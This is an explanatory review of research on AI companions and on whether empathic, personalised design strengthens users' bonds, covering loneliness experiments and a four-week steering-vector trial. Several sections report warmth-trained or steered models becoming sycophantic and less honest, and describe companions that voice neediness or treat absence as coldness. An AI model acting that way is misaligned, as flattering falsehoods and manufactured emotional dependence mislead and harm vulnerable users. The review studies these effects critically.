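# Do empathic, personalised AI companions strengthen users' bonds, and do the bonds help?

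## The claim and the terms it depends on

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, whether or not the maker sold it for that purpose. Two well-known products made for this are Replika, an app that offers each user a chatbot friend or partner, and Character.AI, a site where people talk to characters with particular personalities. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) also describes users who turn a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude into a companion by giving it a persona and a memory. In 2024 Character.AI reported receiving 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume (cited in Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*).

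Some researchers draw the boundary more tightly. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, keep the term for systems whose primary design purpose is companionship. That definition is tidier, but it would exclude a good deal of the behaviour at issue, because companionship often develops without anyone planning it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 51% of participants used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot. Among those who did not name companionship as their main use, nearly half still had at least one conversation of that kind. (These were people who already used chatbots, so the figures are no guide to the population at large.)

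Designers and researchers often claim that a companion will seem more empathic, and that users will bond with it more strongly, if its maker designs it around the user's needs and gives it needs or a character of its own. A bond here is simply the user's felt tie to the companion. Behind the claim there is usually a hope that the bond will do the user good. Taken apart, it contains four links:

1. Designing a companion around needs makes its replies seem more empathic.
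2. Replies that seem empathic strengthen the bond.
3. Personalisation strengthens the bond.
4. A stronger bond leaves the user better off.

Evidence that a chatbot seems empathic doesn't show that users will bond with it or that a bond would help them. *Watching AI Think* (2026), for example, varied whether a chatbot displayed its "thinking" and how it framed that thinking. Participants found emotionally supportive thinking warm and caring, and found the version with no visible thinking less warm. So a small design change can alter how empathic a chatbot seems. The result doesn't show whether those participants would have felt any tie to the chatbot a month later, or whether such a tie would have been good for them. A person can find a reply perceptive and soon forget it, or grow deeply attached to a chatbot that makes their life worse.

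### Empathy, personalisation and customisation

Psychologists distinguish affective empathy, which means responding to another person's state with a corresponding feeling, from cognitive empathy, which means representing that state accurately without necessarily feeling anything. Fabes and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can be said to empathise, but hold that a language model has no machinery for affective empathy. Studies of companions measure perceived empathy, which is the user's impression that the companion empathises, and the closely related perceived responsiveness, which is the user's sense that the other party understands, values and cares for them.

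Fabes and colleagues list five ways a reply can create that impression: it can name the user's emotion, restate the user's position in slightly different words, acknowledge that the reaction makes sense in the circumstances, refer to something the user said earlier, and match the user's vocabulary and tone. A developer can switch any of these on or off with written instructions to the model.

Referring to something the user said earlier is also a form of personalisation, in which the system uses stored information, such as past conversations, to adapt to a user. A companion that asks how the driving test went may seem kind partly because it remembers the test. An experiment that compares a warm companion with memory against a cold one without it therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth and memory. One four-week trial avoided this problem by varying the two independently.

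Customisation means that the user chooses or edits the companion's name, personality, tone, appearance or memory. It often occurs alongside personalisation, and the literature does not use the two words consistently. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) uses "customisation" for adapting a model to a field such as medicine or law, and "personalisation" for adapting it to one person's values, preferences or circumstances through that person's feedback.

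Fabes and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a user with a long-standing companion opens a second session with the same model, name and written personality, but none of the shared history. They predict that the user would experience two different relationships. If they are right, most of what the user is attached to is stored in an editable file of past exchanges.

### What users need

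The usual starting point is self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. It holds that well-being depends on three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of choosing one's own activities, competence is the sense of being effective, and relatedness is the sense of being close to and connected with somebody else.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe how a companion may support or undermine each of these needs. Instant help can give users a shallow sense of competence while their own abilities decline. Advice from a trusted companion may help a person decide, but people take suggestions more readily from those they feel close to, and it is hard to say where help ends and undue influence begins. Steady emotional support may meet the need for relatedness, or it may make human company, with its friction and compromise, seem less worth the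 effort. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found signs that chatbots support all three needs, though the competence people gained often rested on the conversation itself rather than on professional knowledge.

Relatedness makes the claim hard to test because it is nearly the same thing as the bond. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of a chatbot for couples, measures how well the chatbot supports users' needs with a questionnaire that includes the statement "I felt a sense of closeness or emotional support from the chatbot's responses". Someone who agrees with that statement reports both a met need and a degree of closeness. A study that used such an item to measure the need and a closeness rating to measure the bond would find the two related largely because the measures overlap.

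"User needs" can also mean the needs of a particular group. Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026) argue that existing conversational AI lacks emotional nuance and often doesn't account for caregivers' complicated lives. For example, a caregiver may need support at three in the morning and have only ten minutes before someone wakes. A designer wouldn't learn this from a general theory of motivation, and a companion could score well on autonomy, competence and relatedness and still not meet that need.

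### What a companion "needs"

This phrase has two readings, and they lead to very different products.

On one reading, a companion's needs are whatever its character requires to stay coherent. Suppose a developer writes a companion called Ines as a marine biologist with a dry sense of humour. To stay recognisable from week to week, the character needs three things that the user may never notice: a fixed biography, a record of what it has told the user, and a rule that stops details such as its childhood home from changing between conversations.

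On the other reading, they are the needs the companion says it has. For example, the user might return after two days away and Ines might write, "I was miserable without you. Promise me you won't disappear again." That message asks the user for care, and coherence doesn't require it.

Working software contains versions of both coherence and neediness. Feng and colleagues inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, including a companion named pulse. To keep replies coherent, pulse gives its model the time since the user last wrote, so that the model does not answer a days-old message as if the conversation had only paused. Another companion, Miru, comes closer to neediness because its instructions describe a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. The design guidelines for teenagers' companions in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) allow a coherent and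 emotionally nuanced character but rule out jealousy, neediness and simulated distress. The worry about neediness has some basis, since users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported feeling responsible for companions that frequently expressed needs.

Neither reading implies that things can go well or badly for the software. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) assumes that AI systems have no welfare needs. It allows that they may have operational needs, meaning things a system must secure to pursue its goals, and warns that these could conflict with the user's needs.

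### Where the claim comes from

*Embracing Companion Technologies* (Niess and Woźniak, 2020), a philosophical essay, is an early and explicit statement of the claim. It defines a companion technology as an interactive artefact that can evoke empathy in its user. This empathy is the user's feeling for the device, the reverse of the kind discussed so far. Niess and Woźniak draw on German philosophers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to name four qualities of the experience: the device seems to have a mind, seems to have feelings of its own, seems able to hold opinions about the user, and acquires a social role in the household. They connect these qualities to ten psychological needs, including autonomy, competence and relatedness.

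Niess and Woźniak collected no data. To illustrate the framework, they reread two older studies, one of enthusiastic owners of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and one of eight households that had an Amazon Echo smart speaker for twelve weeks. The Roomba owners named their machines, worried when they broke down and in some cases called them family. The Echo households lost interest. Niess and Woźniak suggest that people had to make sense of the Roomba's wandering, whereas the Echo's human voice led people to expect more than it could do. They conclude that an empathetic bond is key to sustained, enjoyable use.

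The comparison is weak evidence because only one group consisted of enthusiasts. If anything, it fits poorly with the claim that later designers took up, since the device people abandoned was the one with human speech. Niess and Woźniak acknowledge this sort of limit and ask readers not to ascribe predictive power to the framework.

In their 2023 taxonomy of the benefits and risks of personalised language models, Kirk and colleagues list "Empathy and Companionship" as a benefit and say that a deeper emotional connection with a personalised model "may" improve perceived companionship. They wrote before personalised models had reached the public at scale, and their evidence of demand for AI companionship was the launch of Replika and Character.AI. They pair the benefit with the risk that users will ascribe human traits to the system and form unhealthy attachments, and they list addiction and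 over-reliance separately.

Two years later, Kirk and colleagues proposed a mechanism. People tend to regard something as a relationship when each party's behaviour affects the other, when neither party is replaceable, and when past exchanges shape later ones. A chatbot that starts afresh every session barely meets these conditions. Storing knowledge about the user lets past exchanges shape later ones and makes the companion hard to replace. The argument is good and yields a testable prediction.

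### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to have designed a companion around both the user's needs and its own, and then measured the bond on an established scale. The closest is *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents Auri, a pet-like character on a messaging app. Some earlier simulated characters also had needs. *Humanoid Agents* (2023), for instance, gave its characters needs for fullness, fun, health, energy and social contact, but it tracked how close the characters were to one another rather than to users.

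Auri has an energy level, a mood, and twelve drives that fall into bodily, psychological and social groups. The software chooses the character's next activity by scoring the candidates:

score = w × (match with bodily drives) + (1 − w) × (match with psychological and social drives)

The weight w rises as energy falls, so Auri favours rest when its energy is low and a concert when it is high. Each activity then changes Auri's energy and mood, which affect the tone of its messages. Auri also remembers earlier conversations, listens more when the user is upset, and lets users adjust its personality.

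The study had 96 participants aged 18 to 26, and its reported 21 days are the combined length of two separate studies. In the longer one, 54 people used Auri for two weeks. Twelve had the full version throughout. The others spent the first week with a version missing one component (images and other multimedia, emotional expression, or shared activities) and then received the full version. Participants who regained emotional expression rated Auri's effect on their mood higher in the second week, at 3.93 on a five-point scale, up from 3.20. But ratings from those who had the full version throughout rose almost as much, from 3.17 to 3.83, and the analysis found no reliable differences between the groups. Growing familiarity with Auri would explain that pattern about as well as its emotional expression does.

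The other 42 people compared Auri with a plainer chatbot that kept its factual memory but had no moods or activities. They used one for five days and the other for only two, and rated their change in mood at 3.67 with Auri and 3.24 with the plainer chatbot. Neither part of the study measured closeness, attachment or alliance. Qin and colleagues asked about coherence, the appropriateness of replies and mood. They had designed Auri to discourage strong attachment.

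*Caring for Vincent* (Lee, Ackermans and colleagues, 2019), an older experiment, compared the two kinds of need instead of combining them. For two weeks, 67 people talked to a chatbot called Vincent. One version led them through exercises in being kinder to themselves, and the other described its own mistakes and asked for advice. Self-compassion, the main outcome, improved significantly only among people whose version asked for advice. Self-compassion is an attitude to oneself, so it could improve without the user feeling much for Vincent.

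### How researchers measure a bond

The simplest instrument is a closeness rating. Lee and colleagues gave the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale once, at the end of their study. Respondents pick which of seven pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best depicts the relationship. The scale takes seconds to answer but does not measure the reasons for the closeness.

Attachment items are more specific. They draw on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe infants and their caregivers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes two of an attachment figure's functions, serving as a safe haven that a person turns to in distress and as a secure base from which they feel able to go out and do things. A high score could reflect a comforting bond, but it could also accompany emotional dependence, in which a user relies on a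 companion for comfort and finds this reliance hard to reduce, or it crowds out other support.

Working alliance, a concept from psychotherapy research, covers agreement on goals and tasks and the personal tie between client and therapist. It suits a coaching chatbot better than a romantic one. All these instruments record only the user's side, which *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out is true of the field in general.

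Researchers can check what people report against how they behave, for example by logging how often someone returns unprompted or seeing whether participants accept an offer to say goodbye when a study ends. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) requires all four of the following before a tie counts as an attachment or a social bond: use that outlasts the novelty, a record of the person seeking contact, separation distress (sadness or longing when access stops) and a statement from the person that the relationship matters. A single laboratory session cannot meet this standard, even if participants give high closeness ratings, because it is too short to show lasting use.

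Loneliness is distinct from closeness to a companion. People who complete the short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a common measure, report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. None of the three questions is about chatbots, so a user can feel very close to a companion and remain just as lonely. Similarly, *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) found that the type of relationship people had with an AI was strongly associated with how far their need for relatedness was satisfied, but only weakly with loneliness.

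### Why a correlation cannot give the direction

A survey might find that people with strong bonds to a companion are lonelier than other people, but the same result could arise in three ways. The companion may have made them lonely by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. They may have been lonely first and gone looking for company. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which loneliness or poor human relationships often came before stronger attachment to an AI. Or something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, may have caused both the bond and the loneliness.

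A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck and researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also reports that participants with a stronger wish for social connection on the first day were more likely to see human qualities in the chatbot over the following three weeks. Because the wish was not assigned, this finding is a correlation and doesn't establish that the wish was the cause, even though it came first.

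Trials can provide only limited evidence on whether bonds do people good, because researchers can assign a companion, a warmer companion, or one that remembers, but they cannot assign a bond. Some participants will become attached and others will not, for reasons that may themselves affect how they fare. Comparing the two groups is therefore observational, even if the trial itself is an experiment.

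## Short experiments on empathic replies

Researchers can test in a single conversation whether warm replies make a chatbot seem empathic, and whether people then feel closer to it. They often start from the interpersonal process model of intimacy, a theory of human relationships that the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988.

### How disclosure leads to closeness

In this theory, intimacy develops in steps. One person discloses something personal, preferably a feeling rather than a fact, and the other responds. Closeness then depends on how the discloser interprets the response. It grows if they feel understood, validated and cared for, which also makes them more likely to disclose again, and they may reveal more the next time.

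Suppose a man tells a friend that he dreads returning to work after his father's death. The reply "You'll be fine" is friendly, but the man may feel that his friend has missed the point. Asking "Is it the work, or everybody asking how you are?" shows that the friend understands something about his situation, and the man will probably say more.

This sequence does not require the responder to feel anything. A friend's feelings matter because they shape the reply and because the discloser infers them from it. The theory therefore predicts that a machine without feelings can still produce closeness, provided its replies give the right impression.

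The theory also suggests that a machine might make users feel understood but not cared for. Many people will accept that software has grasped what they said, which is enough to feel understood. Feeling cared for depends on how they judge the other party's attitude, and someone who is sure that software has no attitudes may find even its kindest reply empty. The theory therefore leaves open how much it matters that users know they are talking to a machine.

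### Warm replies and deeper questions

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, tested the sequence in two experiments with Italian participants, mostly young adults. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes about whatever they liked with one of three versions of a chatbot. The researchers told one version to be warm, empathetic and human-like, told another to be factual and avoid emotional language, and left the third on its default settings. People who talked to the warm version rated it as more empathic and human-like than the others rated theirs, and felt closer to it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, adds that they also reported a stronger sense of belonging, and that the default version scored much like the factual one. The gap therefore wasn't created by making the comparison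 chatbot unusually cold.

The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the questions the chatbot asked. Some participants got small talk, while others got questions adapted from the Fast Friends procedure, a series of increasingly personal questions that psychologists use to bring strangers close quickly. The warm style had the same effects as before. Deeper questions raised closeness only indirectly. People who got them disclosed more, people who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and people who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

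This is the order the theory predicts, but the evidence for the middle steps is weaker than the evidence for the effect of style. The researchers assigned the style and the questions but not the disclosure or the perceived responsiveness, and an open, generous participant might score high on every measure. The warm version was also instructed to be human-like, so the effect can't be attributed to warmth alone.

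In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner who replied either supportively or less supportively. Here too, the style of the reply influenced how participants felt afterwards.

A result from Germany fits the theory less well. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) gave 492 students a text version of the Fast Friends procedure. Participants answered a question and then read their partner's answer to it. They believed the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected every partner answer beforehand, some from people and some from a language model playing invented students. The partner therefore never responded to anything a participant wrote.

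Closeness rose all the same. On a nine-step version of the overlapping-circles scale, participants who read the language model's answers to personal questions, believing that a human had written them, moved up by 1.33 steps on average. Nobody in that study had a partner who could show understanding. Reading another person's apparent confidences seems to be enough to raise a closeness rating, so responsiveness may be one route to closeness among several. (The study had no group that simply waited, so some of the rise may come from familiarity.)

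After personal questions, participants who believed they had a human partner rated closeness at 4.48 when a language model wrote the answers and 3.85 when a person did. After small talk, the ratings did not reliably differ. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to self-disclosure, since its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words.

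If that is right, a companion with a life story of its own should have an advantage. But the comparison of wording covered only six sets of answers from the model and six from people, and the two groups could differ in many other ways. *You Go First* tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning 86 people to a chatbot that either did or did not answer their disclosures with its own. The preliminary findings showed no significant difference, though a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

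### Knowing that it is a machine

A 2025 systematic review found that people rated chatbots' replies as more empathic than health professionals' in 13 of 15 comparisons. These ratings don't show which is the better carer, since a clinician writing between appointments has far less time than a chatbot to add a kind sentence.

Users of AI companions normally know, however, that they are talking to an AI, and this knowledge can lower their ratings. Kleinert and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI. Those participants rated closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 among people who believed their partner was human, although both groups read answers from the same sources. They also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198. Their closeness ratings still rose by about one step during the exchange. Kleinert and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues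 in which AI replies to an emotional situation lost their advantage over human replies once people learned that the replies came from an AI.

The title of Kleinert and colleagues' paper limits the AI's advantage over humans to cases where people think it is human. The data are less clear, because the test of whether the label changed the gap between AI and human answers was not significant (p = 0.155).

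In other experiments, it made little or no difference whether people thought they were talking to a chatbot or a human. In the good-news study, participants felt much the same either way. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people that compared a chatbot with a human partner, found no difference in how intimate participants considered their own disclosures.

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In the good-news study the partner reacted to the participant's own life, while in the German study the partner described treasured memories and friendships, which are hard to take seriously from an AI that has had neither. If so, telling users that they are talking to an AI would do little harm to a companion that listens well, and more harm to one that relies on an invented past. No experiment has yet varied both what users are told and whether the companion listens or talks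 about an invented past.

In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) tested whether people have to see a mind in a companion before they can see it as company. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Each participant read one of two descriptions of a Replika companion called Jackie, then chatted with it for 15 minutes. One description gave Jackie a deep mind and emotions, and the other presented it as a program that simulates warmth without having a mind.

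Participants then rated whether, as a companion, Jackie could be someone they felt in step with and whether it might inspire or improve them. Ratings were generally low. People who had read about a mind gave higher ratings for feeling in step, but not for being inspired or improved. Participants who already thought AI could feel were more likely to think they could feel in step with Jackie, and those who already thought AI could plan and reason were more likely to expect Jackie to help them improve themselves.

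The experiment is weak evidence. When Banks and Li coded what participants wrote about Jackie, the two groups were equally likely to attribute a mind to it, so the descriptions may not have changed anybody's beliefs. The influence could also run the other way, because in Telari and colleagues' first experiment the warm style led people to credit the chatbot with a greater capacity for emotion.

### Loneliness before and after a chat

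Feeling close to a chatbot for a few minutes is of limited use to a lonely person unless it relieves the loneliness. The fullest set of short experiments on whether it does is in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper with six studies.

The first two studies show that lonely people use such products. Users explicitly expressed loneliness in 4.9% of 3,201 conversations from two days on Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008. In the App Store, 19.5% of Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Reviews that mentioned loneliness were more favourable than the rest, but the researchers note that there could be many reasons for this.

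In the third study, participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one activity. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3.

| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie, presented as an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
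| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as the stranger did, and participants felt less lonely after talking to it than they had expected. But the comparison with the stranger is weaker than the abstract suggests. The researchers excluded the half of the 601 recruits who failed a comprehension check, though the results held when they put these people back in. The software also moved people who waited more than a minute for a human partner into the group talking to a chatbot presented as a human. The analysis then dropped the 63% of that group who realised it was a chatbot, so the groups no longer differed by chance alone.

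The claim that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube is weaker still. Loneliness fell by about seven points with the chatbot and three with YouTube. The first fall was significant and the second, in a group of 37 people, narrowly missed significance, but that does not establish that the two falls differ. The human comparison was also undemanding, since the human was a stranger doing paid online tasks. A two-week trial with a human peer provides a harder test.

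For the week-long study, De Freitas and colleagues gave Jessie a newer model, GPT-4, and a memory that kept a running summary of information about the user. In the chatbot group, 314 people completed a 15-minute chat on each of seven days. Another 362 people only reported their loneliness once a day. The chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, and the drop was significant on all seven days.

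The relief recurred but did not build up. The largest drop in loneliness came on the first day, and the later drops were all of a similar size. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, but no faster among people who talked to Jessie. Repeated relief with no clear lasting gain may be worth having, but it is a smaller benefit than the paper's title implies.

In their fifth study, De Freitas and colleagues examined why the chats helped. They assigned 1,381 people to the companion, to a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or to a chatbot that helped only with grammar, unit conversion and basic arithmetic. All three ran on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change reliably with the limited chatbot.

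Participants also rated how heard they felt, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot performed, for instance in keeping track of context. The companion scored 71 out of 100 on feeling heard and the assistant 25, while their performance scores were closer, at 82 and 69. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the companion's advantage over the assistant in reducing loneliness, more than performance did. The paper reports 2.7 points for performance, but the group averages imply that this figure and the one for the limited chatbot were swapped, and that the right number is nearer 1.2.

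This fits the intimacy theory but, as in the Italian experiments, the researchers measured participants' sense of being heard rather than assigning it. The chatbots also differed in other ways. The companion had a human name and appeared to be "writing", whereas the assistant was called "AI assistant", displayed a processing notice, and had a label under each message identifying it as AI-generated. These differences could explain some of the companion's advantage.

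Asking about loneliness beforehand may have prompted people to report an improvement, so in a sixth study De Freitas and colleagues asked 713 people only after the conversation. Average loneliness was 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 with the limited chatbot. The companion group still reported less loneliness, although the comparison was again with 15 minutes of a chatbot that turns down nearly every request.

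### What warmth can cost

Companion makers therefore have good reason to train their models to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined what else this training changes. (An earlier version appeared as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).) They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, instructing it to make the replies warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original on questions of fact, medical knowledge, common misconceptions and disinformation.

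The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models. The average increase in the results is 7.4 percentage points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on trivia, at 4.9. When the user also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap between warm and original models was 11 points. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

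The gap grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness, whereas anger and happiness made no significant difference. This matters particularly for companions, because the intimacy process begins with disclosing a painful feeling, and the warm models were least reliable when users did that.

Further training can make a language model perform worse whatever the tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the drop in the warm models' performance.

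Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale and added a control that the earlier work lacked, a model trained on the original replies without any change in tone. Training on these replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between chatty training conversations and the factual questions in the tests. When they used training data that matched the tests better, warm models kept most of their accuracy.

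Their own figures still show a drop in honesty. One of their tests checks whether a model's statements under pressure contradict the beliefs indicated by its other answers. Even with the better-matched data, warm training lowered honesty scores in all three model families, in Llama's case from 0.50 to 0.27. Training that varied the tone with the subject lowered the scores less in two families and raised them in the third.

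The dispute over accuracy is unresolved, partly because the two teams used different models. Shi and colleagues trained only small ones, while the cold-style control included larger ones, such as GPT-4o. Neither team trained a large model on the unaltered replies, a comparison that would settle it.

Two other studies from 2026 examined instructions rather than training. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* had 13 language models play characters of varying agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. Yet most models were less sycophantic when they played a character than when they played none, so giving a companion a personality need not make it more sycophantic, and the effect depends on which personality it has.

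*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but it also made most of them worse at acknowledging users' feelings where that was appropriate. A developer can evidently swap one fault for the other by adding a sentence or two of instructions. Avoiding both is harder, and probably more important for a companion that people turn to when they feel low.

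### Closeness after minutes

The Italian participants in the free-form experiment had eight minutes with their chatbot, and most of the others had about fifteen. These sessions were too short to show a lasting bond, however close participants felt at the end.

These participants also did not choose their chatbots or decide for themselves to go back. Even in the week-long study, people returned each day for chats the researchers had scheduled, with a $15 bonus for completing all seven. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely they felt but not how attached they were to Jessie. Early enthusiasm may also wear off. The same paper cites research from 2021 in which people found a less capable chatbot more predictable and less enjoyable over time, and newer companions also lost appeal over the weeks of the four-week trial that varied warmth and memory separately.

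## A four-week trial that varied warmth and memory separately

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the trial that separates the effect of a companion's warmth from the effect of its memory. Between April and June 2025 they had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and they set the two features independently. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They posted the paper that December and later revised it. (The revised version counts 3,534 participants in the two main studies, two more than the first version.)

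"Warmth" is a loose name for what the researchers call relationship-seeking behaviour, which covers personality, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, along with growing self-disclosure and signs of interest in a continuing relationship. The trial is therefore also relevant to giving a companion its own character, though it cannot show which of these behaviours had which effect. Here, the warm versions of the chatbot are those the researchers made more relationship-seeking, and the cold versions are those they made less so.

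### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every word or fragment of a word has a long list of numbers, its activations, which carry the information that later layers use. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations at one layer, and the later layers then work with the altered numbers:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

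The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At +1 they add the whole vector, and the replies become much more relationship-seeking. At −1 they subtract it, and the replies become formal and distant. At 0 they leave the model unchanged.

To find a suitable vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of test conversations, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. If a user mentioned failing an exam, one reply might be "I was gutted to hear that" and the other might list the dates for a resit. They then adjusted the numbers in the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. They trained 32 candidates and chose one for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The chosen vector strongly affected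 behaviour and did little damage to coherence.

The researchers steered the model because users can undo written instructions, though instructions would have been simpler. They tested this by simulating users who asked the chatbot, midway through a conversation, to behave like a close friend or more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. Participants in the trial therefore could not easily change their condition by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

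In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier λ, and the replies stayed coherent. The steered model also kept most of its ability on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. But sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The warm versions were therefore probably more inclined to agree with users, as expected from Ibrahim and colleagues' work on warmth training, and this may explain some of their appeal.

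### The design

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to emotional or political conversations, and to a chatbot with or without memory. This gave 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. Because the three assignments were independent, the memory and topic comparisons each include every participant, with roughly a thousand people on each side.

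The main analysis of warmth compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones (about 800 people on each side) and leaves out the unsteered model, which is between them in warmth. A six-point difference is therefore the effect of a warm chatbot compared with a deliberately cold one, and the effect compared with an ordinary chatbot would probably be smaller.

Chatbots without memory started every conversation afresh. For those with memory, another model (GPT-4o) summarised each conversation afterwards, recording facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given, and anything the chatbot had said about its own identity. The researchers added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions and told it to use them. Memory could therefore help the chatbot adapt to the user and keep its own character consistent from day to day.

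Conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Participants chose from a menu of 25 topics, which covered health, careers and relationships for the emotional group and UK policy for the political group. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for the proposal. On Fridays, participants also answered questions about their attachment to the chatbot. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session, which is unusually high for a month of daily tasks. Because so few people dropped out, and at similar rates across conditions, dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

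A second study gave 1,506 other people a single session and questioned them again a month later, with no sessions in between. The researchers randomised warmth, topic and memory in this study too, but they did not randomise who entered which study. Any comparison between one session and a month of sessions is therefore observational, and people who sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from people who sign up for a single chat.

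### Appeal faded as separation distress grew

After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful they found the chatbot. Over the month, they rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. The 0.2-point difference in helpfulness was not significant.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Novelty wearing off could explain the fall but not the rise, and some people evidently came to like a plain, formal chatbot once they were used to it.

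Developers usually train models on the preferences people express in single conversations, when warmth is most attractive. Kirk and colleagues therefore conclude that this method will overestimate how much warmth users want in the long run.

Attachment did not decline along with the chatbot's appeal. The main measure was separation distress, measured by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Perceived understanding, which is close to what other studies call perceived responsiveness, combined three items on whether participants felt connected to the chatbot, felt that it understood them, and felt that it was aware of their thoughts and emotions. Reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice or information.

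Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised perceived understanding by 10.34 points, separation distress by 6.04 and reliance by 2.71. They also raised willingness to share personal thoughts by 2.47 points, though this was already high, averaging 68 across all conditions while the other measures averaged between 42 and 50. These differences are modest on 100-point scales, but they come from a large randomised comparison and last well beyond a single session. This trial provides the best support for the part of the designers' claim that says warm replies strengthen the bond.

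Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may reflect that coming loss more than an attachment that had been deepening all month.

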